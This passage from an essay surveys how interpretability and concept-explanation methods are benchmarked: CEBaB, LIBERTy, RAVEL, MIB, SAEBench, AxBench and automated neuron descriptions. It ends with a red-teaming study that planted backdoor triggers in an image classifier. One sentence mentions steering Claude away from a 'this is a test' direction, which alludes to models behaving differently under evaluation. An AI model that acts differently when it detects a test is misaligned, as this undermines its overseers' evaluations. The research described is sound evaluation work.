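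CEBaB addressed much of the 2021 complaint within about a year. It provided reference effects for individual texts and compared several concept methods. It was limited to short reviews and four concepts with no causal links between them. Better service does not improve the food, for example, so the problem of the applicant whose education depends on her gender does not arise in CEBaB.

### Generating applicants, patients and nurses

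LIBERTy, published in January 2026, replaces the human editors with a structural causal model and a language model. Toker and colleagues produce each pair of texts in six steps:

1. Define the causal graph and an equation for every concept.
2. Draw the noise and compute the concept values, causes before effects.
3. Draw a persona (a few facts about the person's life) and a template (an outline based on real texts or an interview script).
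4. Give the concept values, persona and template to GPT-4o, which writes the text. The temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, is zero.
5. Change one concept, keep all the noise, and recompute whatever depends on that concept.
6. Have GPT-4o write the text again with the new values and the same persona and template.

With a higher temperature, GPT-4o might write an entirely different story the second time, for reasons unrelated to the concept. At temperature zero, it tends to write nearly the same generic text for everyone, but the personas and templates restore some variety.

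| Dataset | What the model must predict | Concepts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Whether a nurse faces no violence, verbal violence or physical violence, from an interview | Gender, age, race, department and three others | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza, from a forum post | Seven symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | An applicant's quality on a three-point scale, from a personal statement | Gender, race, age, education and four others | 998 |

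The texts average over 300 words. In the disease data, the disease causes its symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the true diagnosis, though it may well change the model's diagnosis.

The researchers explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on the generated texts, and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only written instructions.

### Two ways to score an explanation

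Suppose a model assigns CVs to three classes. The table shows invented effects of two changes to one CV, and an explanation method's estimates of those effects.

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, reference effect | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Gender, estimate | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Education, reference effect | −0.15 | −0.25 | +0.40 |
| Education, estimate | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |

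Error distance measures how far an estimate is from the reference effect. It is the mean of three distances that CEBaB also uses. For gender, the straight-line distance between the two rows is 0.14. The cosine distance, which compares only their directions, is 0.13, and the difference between their lengths is 0.10. The error distance is about 0.13, and a perfect estimate would score 0.

Order-faithfulness measures whether the method puts the two changes in the right order. A method should rank one change above another only if its true effect is larger, which Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) proposed as a minimum condition for faithfulness in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. To score this, LIBERTy subtracts one change's effect from the other's for each class, then checks whether the reference and the estimate give the same sign. Subtracting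 the education effects from the gender effects gives (+0.05, +0.15, −0.20) for the reference and (+0.10, −0.05, −0.05) for the estimates. The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. The final score averages over all texts and pairs of changes, and 1 is perfect.

Order-faithfulness and the ranking measure that Pfau and colleagues used for images both ignore the scale of a method's estimates, and guessing scores about half on either. But the image measure ranks images by the effect of one concept, while order-faithfulness ranks different concept changes to the same text.

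### What did well on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods. Five use matching, as CEBaB's naive baseline does, and average over the three best matches. They differ in how they choose similar texts.

| Method | How it estimates an effect | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | Matches texts with an encoder trained on the prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
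| ConVecs | Matches texts by the predicted probabilities of their concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Matches texts by their predicted concepts, like CEBaB's baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Sentence matching | Matches texts with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Pre-trained matching | Matches texts with an encoder not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual generation | Has Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
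| LEACE | Erases the concept from the model's activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| ConceptShap with TCAV | Divides credit among concept vectors | – | – |

(An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, and similar lists indicate similar texts.)

The figures for LEACE, the concept erasure method, cover only the disease data and the three trained models, because erasing a concept makes sense for a symptom but not for a person's age. On the same data and models, counterfactual generation averages 0.59 for error and 0.47 for order, so LEACE is slightly worse on error and about equal on order. Fine-tuned matching is much better than both, at 0.29 for error and 0.79 for order.

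ConceptShap gives explanations only for whole datasets, so Toker and colleagues scored its concept ranking separately. The ranking averaged 0.44, 0.33 and 0.45 on the three datasets, which is no better than a random ranking. ConceptShap measures how much concepts contribute to a model's accuracy, which differs somewhat from their effect on the output, but someone who used it to find out what a model relies on would still have been badly misled.

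All six of the better methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, as did the naive baseline on CEBaB. The two that use its activations, LEACE and ConceptShap, did poorly. This is awkward for interpretability research, though LIBERTy includes only these two activation-based methods, and neither is one of the newer tools for studying language models.

The advantage of fine-tuned matching also depends heavily on the model. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa-v3 but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where Approx had an error of 0.53. The matching encoder is a DeBERTa model trained on the same task, so it probably resembles DeBERTa-v3 much more than GPT-4o. When GPT-4o judged CVs, counterfactual generation had the lowest error, 0.43 against 0.50 for fine-tuned matching, although matching was still better at the order (0.65 against 0.60). Users of large general-purpose models should therefore not expect the average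 result.

### Why generated counterfactuals won before and lost here

Earlier results on CEBaB had the opposite ranking. Gat and colleagues asked ChatGPT to edit the reviews and got an average error of 0.30, compared with 0.58 for Approx and 0.66 for choosing a random review with the right concept value. Matching with an encoder trained on star ratings, the closest equivalent to the best method on LIBERTy, also had an error of 0.66.

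Gat and colleagues proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, but they assumed that these counterfactuals are correct on average. On LIBERTy, explanations based on generated counterfactuals ranked concepts' effects no better than chance, so Gemini's edits evidently did not meet that condition.

Toker and colleagues attribute this to the different reference texts. In CEBaB, the reference is a review with a small edit made by a person, and a language model asked to make the same edit produces something similar. In LIBERTy, the equations generate the reference text. An editor who turns the applicant above into a man cannot know that he should now have a master's degree, because that depends on noise the CV doesn't show. Matching lacks this information too, but it selects from other texts generated by the same equations, so its estimates reflect those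 equations on average.

This cannot be the whole explanation. Generated counterfactuals did worst on the disease data (0.67 for error and 0.36 for order), where hidden consequences are rare because five of the seven symptoms influence no other symptom. Gemini and GPT-4o may express a missing symptom differently. For instance, one may write "I have no fever" while the other does not mention fever. For Llama 3.1 on these data, the order-faithfulness of generated counterfactuals was 0.10, far below chance. Ties may be partly responsible, since an estimated difference of exactly zero agrees in sign only with another zero.

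In three benchmarks, the winning method also resembled the process that had produced the reference, which should worry anyone choosing a method from a benchmark. People edited the reviews in CEBaB, and a method that edits reviews won. Gat and colleagues built another benchmark from tweets, with reference edits written by GPT-4. Edits by ChatGPT won there, with an error of 0.39 against 0.59 for the best matching method. In LIBERTy, GPT-4o writes complete texts from the equations, and the winning method picks from other texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same equations.

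When a person changes only the service in a review and BERT's rating rises, the edit caused the rise. Toker and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that CEBaB measures how well models imitate human editing rather than causal effects. For restaurant reviews, where the four concepts do not cause one another, a careful edit seems a reasonable counterfactual. The auditor also needs an edit when he asks about equally qualified men and women.

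### What else changes between the two texts

LIBERTy's reference effects can include accidental differences in wording. In one example in the paper, the only concept that changes is a marketing applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium. But in the second statement she adds that she has led teams and made brands more visible. If a model scores that statement higher, her leadership experience may be the reason. This still counts as an effect of her background under the formal definition, because GPT-4o is part of the causal model, but an auditor would call it an error.

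Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with a similar problem in reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. They have a language model rewrite an answer to change one property, such as its sentiment, but the model also changes other things. They therefore have it rewrite the new version back to the original sentiment, and compare the two rewritten versions. Both contain the side effects of rewriting, so these largely cancel out. GPT-4o writes both of LIBERTy's texts, which removes differences in general style but not accidental differences like the added leadership. Having GPT-4o write each text twice from the same values, with a trivial change to the prompt, would show how large these accidental differences are.

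Toker and colleagues call their individual reference effects exact, arguing that GPT-4o always writes the same text at temperature zero. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) confirms only that this should be true in theory, and *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's answers to the same request could still vary at that setting. The difference in a model's output between two saved texts is exact, but GPT-4o might have written a different pair.

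Some concepts may also be missing from the texts. Thirteen people checked a sample and found 94.2% of the concept values overall but only 84.7% in the CVs. If GPT-4o leaves out the concept that is supposed to change, the pair mostly measures accidental differences.

### Whose causal graph?

The researchers chose the equations. They based the graph for workplace violence on a study of nurses in Minnesota and the other graphs on medical knowledge and employment statistics, but the numbers in the equations are their own simplifications. The equation for education, for example, is not a realistic description of society, because it treats race as a scale from 0 to 3 (Black, Hispanic, White, Asian) and adds 0.4 for each step.

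Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation must be faithful to the model, whether or not the model has learned anything true about the world. This is a good defence of using artificial texts. But the equations also determine the size of the reference effect. If they gave gender a weight of 0.8 in education instead of 0.4, switching an applicant's gender would change her degree more often, and the reference effect of gender on the same model would usually grow. So the reference effect depends partly on the researchers' assumptions, and the ranking of methods might change under a different graph.

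GPT-4o wrote the texts and is also one of the models that judge them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models prefer CVs they wrote themselves to ones written by people, even after controlling for quality. A constant preference would cancel out when we subtract one score from the other, since GPT-4o wrote both CVs. The preference could still matter if GPT-4o scores its own CVs so high that a better degree cannot raise the scores much. The effect sizes for GPT-4o may therefore not apply to CVs that people write.

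The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also date from 2024, and far stronger ones have replaced them. A newer editor might produce better counterfactuals than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but no editor can recover an applicant's hidden noise from her CV.

### Is a rank order enough for an auditor?

Gat and colleagues illustrate order-faithfulness with a hiring model, where it matters whether gender counts for more than experience. An auditor would object if gender counted at all. Suppose he examines two companies' models, with these true effects on the probability of a recommendation:

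| Concept change | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's to master's degree | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Five more years of experience | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Woman to man | +0.10 | 0.00 |

The order is the same for both, so a method could have perfect order-faithfulness and still not show him which company discriminates. Order-faithfulness is useful for a developer deciding which problem to work on first. The auditor needs the size of the effect, which error distance measures, and he needs to know that the method gives zero when the true effect is zero.

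LIBERTy has no negative controls. In all three of its graphs, every concept is a direct or indirect cause of the label or an effect of it, so a trained model has some reason to use each one. Researchers could easily add a concept that appears in the texts but has no connection to the label, such as the applicant's favourite sport, though they would still have to check that the model ignores it.

He would also have to know whether the figure is a direct or a total effect. In LIBERTy's equations, gender influences an applicant's quality only through education and what follows from it. A model that reads only the qualifications would still have a non-zero reference effect for gender, because switching the gender sometimes changes the degree. An explanation that correctly reported no direct discrimination would then lose points. Researchers can also use the graphs to compute direct effects by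 holding the mediators fixed, and a benchmark for auditors should score explanations against both effects.

A model's explanations of its own answers also need to be tested. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares each concept's causal effect on the model's answers with how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. If an applicant's gender changes the answers but the explanations mention only experience, the model gets a low faithfulness score.

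Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model reacts to each concept by adding up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. The highest possible value is 2. For GPT-4o judging CVs, the average was 0.21 for gender and 0.68 for education. They believe GPT-4o's low sensitivity to demographic concepts comes from deliberate training after the main phase. But GPT-4o reacted about as weakly to certificates (0.23) and volunteering (0.25), which are not demographic. Accidental differences between the texts raise all these figures, because absolute changes cannot cancel out, so the figures don't show whether the true effect of gender is close to zero. In the workplace violence data, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race (0.72) than the other four models did.

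## What do benchmarks of language-model internals test?

The methods that did best on LIBERTy used only the models' inputs and outputs. Much current research instead studies the internals of language models, and benchmarks for this work have existed since 2024. Pfau and colleagues made their complaint in 2021, so whether it applies to these benchmarks depends on what each one measures.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. For example, a researcher might claim that twenty of a model's several hundred components are enough to determine whom "she" refers to in a sentence.

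A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into components called features. One feature might stand for "French text". The autoencoder typically finds many more features than there are numbers in the layer, but only a few are active at a time.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector. For example, Anthropic's researchers steered Claude by subtracting the direction for "this is a test" from its activations.

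### Moving Paris to Asia

RAVEL (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether a method can separate the attributes of an entity, such as a city's country, continent and language. The method takes a language model and an attribute and must find the part of the activations that encodes the attribute.

Suppose a researcher uses a method to find the part of a model's activations that encodes a city's continent. To test the result, the researcher runs the model on a question about Paris but replaces that part with the corresponding part from a run on Tokyo. If the method found the right part, the model should now answer that Paris is in Asia, but it should still answer that people there speak French. RAVEL averages how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. A method that replaced all the activations would change the other attributes too, and one that replaced none would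 leave the continent unchanged, so neither could score much more than half.

Huang and colleagues compared methods on Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. A method they introduced in the same paper did best. It learns from examples to meet both conditions at once, and it looks for directions that can involve many neurons. They took its success as a sign that researchers need to look beyond single neurons.

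RAVEL is far closer to semantic interpretability than ROAR. It uses concepts that people can name, and a method scores well if it changes one concept and leaves the rest alone. Such a method would help the auditor of the hiring model, because it is hard to rewrite a CV so that only the applicant's gender differs. If the method could separate gender from education inside the model, he could change gender there instead.

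However, RAVEL measures only whether the model gives the right new answer, not how far a probability moves. Also, a city's continent clearly matters when the question is about its continent, whereas an auditor is trying to find out whether gender matters to the hiring model.

### Planted circuits and located circuits

InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tests circuit-finding methods on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The circuits are known in advance because the researchers choose a simple algorithm, such as one that counts the x's in a string, and train the network to carry out each step in an assigned component. During training, they copy activations from one run to another and penalise the network unless its output changes as the algorithm's would. They also train the other components to have no effect on the output. The methods then have to recover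 the components that carry out the algorithm.

Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained in this way kept the planted circuit and were more realistic than networks compiled directly from an algorithm. InterpBench therefore has true negatives, which most of the benchmarks in earlier sections lack. If a method includes a component that has no effect, it is certainly wrong. But the right answer is a list of components. From it, the developer of the tissue classifier could learn where a computation happens, but not whether that computation concerns contrast or cell shape.

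MIB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) has two tracks, and the first also concerns circuits. A typical task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". The method ranks the model's components or connections by their importance for the task. The researcher keeps the highest-ranked ones and overwrites the rest with activations from a run on a slightly different sentence. If m is the model's performance on the task, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

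f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything overwritten, so a value of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole network.

MIB repeats this for circuits of different sizes and summarises the results in two ways. Suppose a small, a medium and a large circuit have faithfulness 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2. Counting the three equally, the average is 0.87 and the average distance from 1 is 0.27. The large circuit does better than the whole network, which can happen if it leaves out components that hurt performance. Its score above 1 raises both figures, which counts as an improvement on the first but a worse result on the second. The second figure is more relevant to understanding how the model actually works.

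Mueller and colleagues found that two kinds of method did best on this track. One estimates each connection's effect, usually from gradients, and the other learns which connections it can switch off.

This is an ablation benchmark applied to components instead of pixels. It avoids some of ROAR's problems because it doesn't retrain the model and fills the gaps with activations from a real sentence, but it has the same limit for semantic uses. The auditor could take two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and look for the circuit that produces the difference in score. He would first have to compare the two scores, and that comparison already gives him the effect of changing the name.

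The second track, which is more like RAVEL, tests whether a method can find a causal variable, a quantity that the model may compute on the way to its answer. In 17 + 25, for example, the ones add up to 12, so there is a 1 to carry. If a method has correctly found where the model stores this 1, replacing it with a 0 from another sum should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method on this track learned a direction from examples of the variable. The features of sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues, also reports that it takes about as many neurons as sparse autoencoder features to account for a computation.

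Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) argue in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that the highly controlled settings of RAVEL, InterpBench and MIB limit what these benchmarks can contribute to our understanding of frontier models. They are organising a competition on mathematical olympiad problems instead. But this control also gives the benchmarks a right answer to score against. Nobody knows which circuit a frontier model uses for a hard geometry problem, so a benchmark on such problems can't score whether an explanation identifies the right circuit. The competition scores predictions of the model's behaviour instead.

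### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Some are traditional technical measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder reproduces the activations. Others are closer to practical uses, and one of these addresses nearly the same problem that the flawed tissue classifier had.

The researchers train a small classifier to predict people's professions from a language model's activations on short biographies. In the training data, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier can rely on gender. They then remove the autoencoder features most closely connected with gender and test the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 95%, the removal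 has closed (80 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 57% of the gap.

This measure uses a named concept and a realistic fault. But the researchers use labelled examples to select the features, so they already know that gender is the problem, whereas the developer in the earlier example has to discover that the problem is contrast.

Karvonen and colleagues found that better technical scores did not reliably lead to better results on the more practical measures. The Matryoshka autoencoder design, for example, did slightly worse on the technical measures but was much better at separating concepts. Google DeepMind's team had come to a similar conclusion about its own work, as described earlier.

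AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability methods with the tools that people would otherwise use. Its main result is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. The benchmark covers hundreds of concepts and has two tasks. A method must detect whether a text contains a concept, and it must steer the model to include the concept in its answer to an unrelated request.

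For steering, another language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the request and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the request.

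Asking the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, subtracting averages, the simplest way to compute a CAV, was among the best methods. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tasks. They were at some disadvantage because they learn their features without labels, while most of the other methods could learn each concept from examples. Also, the concepts came from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features. If a description was wrong, the feature got a low score because it was tested on a concept it didn't represent.

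Even a perfect detection score would not show that a model uses a concept because, as with CAVs, a layer can encode a concept that later layers do not use. Steering does show an effect on the output, but the intervention may be much larger than anything that happens in ordinary use. A hiring model might change its recommendation when a researcher adds a strong "woman" vector and still treat real applications from men and women the same way.

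### What a user could learn from these scores

The table compares the benchmarks with the five requirements for concept explanations.

| Benchmark | Names a usable concept | Direction and size of effect | Single cases or datasets | No effect where there is none | Compared with cheaper tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Yes, chosen in advance | Only whether the answer changes | Single cases, averaged | Partly: other attributes must not change | No |
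| InterpBench | No | No | One task at a time | Yes, for components | No |
| MIB, circuits | No | Only for components | One task at a time | Partly: unneeded components cost space | No |
| MIB, variables | Steps in a task | Only whether the answer changes | Single cases, averaged | No | Only with plain neurons |
| SAEBench | In some measures | In some measures | Datasets | In some measures | Partly |
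| AxBench | Yes | No | Single texts, averaged | For detection only | Yes, for steering |

The 2021 complaint still applies fairly well to the circuit benchmarks. It applies less well to RAVEL and AxBench, which use named concepts and can expose a method that points to the wrong part of the model. Unlike CEBaB and LIBERTy, however, none of these benchmarks compares a method's estimate of how much a concept affects a decision with a reference effect. A method could rank first on all of them without anyone having checked whether an auditor could use it to measure how much gender changes a recommendation.

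### Scoring descriptions automatically

With RAVEL or AxBench, researchers choose the concept first and then look for it in the model. They can also start from a neuron or feature and ask what it stands for. A large model has far too many neurons for people to read, so in 2023 a team at OpenAI had one language model describe the neurons of another. The procedure has three steps:

1. Show a language model some passages in which the neuron fires strongly, with the activation for each token (a word or part of a word), and have it write a short description.
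2. Give a language model only the description and some new text, and have it guess the activation for each token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

The score rewards descriptions that predict when the neuron fires. A description can get a good score and still miss something important. In an appendix to Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, one example is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role for tornadoes. Here are invented activations for such a neuron on four words, with guesses based on the description "Colorado":

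| Word | Real activation | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 9 | 9 |
| tornado | 6 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the guesses and the real activations is 0.78. A straight-line fit to the guesses therefore accounts for 61% of the variation in the activations (0.78² ≈ 0.61), even though the description leaves out tornadoes.

The OpenAI team found that few neurons met even this standard. According to the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the team's descriptions explained more than half of the variance for 5,203 (1.7%) of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

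A simpler score, called detection, measures only whether a model can predict if the neuron will fire somewhere in a passage. Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire report 95% accuracy at distinguishing passages where the neuron fires from random text. This comparison is easy because random text rarely mentions any American state. The description "American states" would therefore score almost as well as "Colorado" for the Colorado neuron. Telling the two descriptions apart would require passages about other states, such as Utah.

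Their third measure is more demanding. They switch a neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, then put back activations guessed from the description and measure how much of the damage this repairs. If the best possible repair would recover 100 units of damage and the guesses recover 73, the score is 73%, the figure they report for strong activations. Mistakes count more when they affect the model's predictions more, so a missed tornado would lower the score a lot if the prediction at that point depended on the neuron and very little otherwise.

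### When a neuron fires and what it does

A description can predict a neuron's activations perfectly without saying anything about its effect on the output. For the neurons that these researchers study, the reason is simple. On input x, a neuron computes an activation a(x) and adds

a(x) × w

to the stream of numbers that later layers read. The vector w is fixed after training. Automated scoring tests a description of a(x), but the effect on the output also depends on w and on what the later layers do with it.

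Two neurons in a hiring model could both fire on CVs from women with the same strength. For the first neuron, w makes the word "she" more likely when the model writes a summary, while for the second it makes the word "reject" more likely. The description "CVs from women" is equally accurate for both neurons and gets the same score, but the auditor has reason to worry only about the second.

Even the repair test would not distinguish a neuron that promotes "she" from one that promotes "reject". The researchers put back a guessed activation, but the neuron's own w still determines which word it promotes, so the guesser doesn't need to know the word.

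*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds "John" to the output when the model has to name either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to combine two unrelated subjects when judged by what makes it fire, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. The automated description of when it fires doesn't mention "John".

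The sign of the activation also matters. This neuron adds "John" only when its activation is negative, so it adds the opposite of its w. A user who knew w but not the sign would get the effect backwards.

Researchers can deal with much of this by describing both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used both to select neurons. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods. For detecting harmful text, the neurons did better than searching for keywords or similar passages but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So even when the descriptions are good, a tool that needs less compute or is more conventional may do the job better.

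### The same scores on random networks

The randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues devised for saliency maps can also be applied to these scores. Researchers have compared sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary transformers with ones trained on transformers with random weights. The usual average scores often did not distinguish between the two kinds of transformer.

The structure that the autoencoder finds in a network with random weights may come from the text. The network still receives real text, and the word "Colorado" enters it as the same vector every time. A feature that fires on this word is easy to describe and its activations are easy to predict, even though the network has learned nothing about Colorado.

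The experiments also showed that some features of trained models clearly came from learned computation, but an average over thousands of features does not identify them. A good score on a trained model is therefore hard to interpret without the score for the same model with random weights. If the trained model scores 0.80 and the random one scores 0.75, most of the 0.80 is not evidence of anything the model learned.

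### Do 90% of neurons have one main job?

In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that language models are much easier to read than most researchers believe. He works at Goodfire and had started the OpenAI project that could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. (A neuron has two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations.)

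The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, tools and definitions. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the work is good, says this was not an apples-to-apples comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a better one. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure from 2023, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Because the model was the same, the whole difference between 1.7% and 70% is due to better tools and a different standard. Sampling error could move the 70% by only about 4 points either way.

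How much is due to the standard is hard to say, because "one main job" can mean many things. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Suppose this neuron fires on 100 passages, 60 with "iy" in other words, 25 with "diy" and 15 with "do it yourself". These numbers are invented, but they show how the rule decides the result:

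| Rule | Does the neuron have one job? |
|---|---|
| A single pattern must account for 90% of the passages | No, the largest accounts for 60% |
| Related offshoots count as the same job | Yes |
| Only the strongest 50 activations count, and these are all on "iy" | Yes |

Cammarata says that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as "one thing", and he cautions against relying too heavily on the number. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

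Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the definition is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he said that several of the examples still look like neurons with more than one meaning. A clever person can find something in common between almost any two things after seeing them, and the best protection against this is to test the proposed meaning on new inputs. A well-known neuron in an image model fires for animal faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now says that it detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell or the face of a dobermann. These results are good evidence for his description if he predicted them beforehand, but much weaker evidence if he chose the description because it fitted them.

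Later work from November 2026 supports the general idea but counts different things. Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activity in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by its role in the model's computation. They report that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the others. Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. That figure could be correct even if many neurons contributed several unrelated concepts at different times.

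Another of Goodfire's results also depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) point out that this model sends each token to a few of its many "experts", and that Goodfire counted only the neurons in the chosen experts. Including another expert that is always active raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%.

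They also measured the share of neurons that 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, need to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. If 3% of these 286,000 neurons remained unexplained, in line with Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, that would be more than 8,000 for each token.

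Whether this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to find an interesting neuron and test what it does can ignore the other 8,000, but an auditor who wants to certify that gender has no effect can't, because the effect might come from one of them or from several neurons together that each look harmless. Nanda likewise says it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, even if researchers can make sense of some of what each neuron does.

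### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standards for claims about a model's internals. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and the interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if researchers can use it to tell in advance what the model will do under new conditions, especially where it will fail.

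They illustrate the standards with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and uses the masculine form for the doctor. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form, and in her data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or to men, which would mean the model is using the masculine form correctly. Every example fits both explanations. The sentence "The doctor is a woman" distinguishes them, because the neuron should fire if it responds to doctors but not if it responds to men. The slides on which irregular nuclei and high contrast always occur together pose the same problem, and the solution is again to test a case where only one of the two is present.

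Lee and colleagues then judge four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

(Concept bottleneck models estimate named concepts and compute their predictions from these. Attention maps show which words a model draws on at each step. Probing trains a small classifier to detect a property in the activations, like the one used to compute a CAV.)

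None of the four meets all three standards. The table's entries are the researchers' own judgements, based on earlier studies rather than a common test, and some are debatable. The case against sparse autoencoders is the best documented. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a feature for refusing harmful requests, found in text formatted as chats, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Barez and colleagues also list known problems with these autoencoders, including features that change between training runs.

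The "yes" for probing is weaker than it looks, because a probe can find the same property in every run even if the model never uses it. Lee and colleagues accept that falsifiability and reproducibility are not enough to justify an intervention, and rely on the third standard for the rest of the justification.

The claim that a particular neuron detects pointed shapes meets these standards. It rules out snails' shells, anyone can check it, and it makes predictions about untested pictures. The claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job is harder to test. The group that criticised Goodfire's figures is planning a labelling study of it, but if they find 60%, Cammarata can reply that they defined "one job" too narrowly, unless both sides agree on a definition before the labelling starts.

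## Can a method be scored by what it reveals about a model's behaviour?

A researcher can test whether an interpretability method helps someone find out how a model behaves, which avoids arguing about what counts as "one job" for a neuron. She builds a model with a property hidden from the investigator, for example a hiring model that rejects anyone who mentions golf. The investigator, a person or another language model, gets the method's output and tries to name the property or predict the model's answers to new inputs. The researcher compares the result with that of an investigator who worked without the method. People also predict a model's answers in simulatability tests, but here the researcher has chosen what the model does.

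### Planted triggers in an image classifier

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted 12 triggers in a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A trigger is a feature that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. Four were small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole photograph, such as the texture of elephant skin, which produced "ice cream". The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which produced "cicada". To plant a pasted picture or a style, the researchers added it to about one in 3,000 training images and changed the labels. The pasted pictures and styles worked on 82 to 100% of test images, while the ordinary objects worked on 31 to 43%.

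Casper and colleagues first gave 16 saliency methods photographs that already contained a pasted trigger, and checked whether the resulting heat maps highlighted it. Most methods had trouble beating a simple edge detector. This was an easy test, because a developer who has such photographs can often find the trigger just by looking at the network's mistakes.

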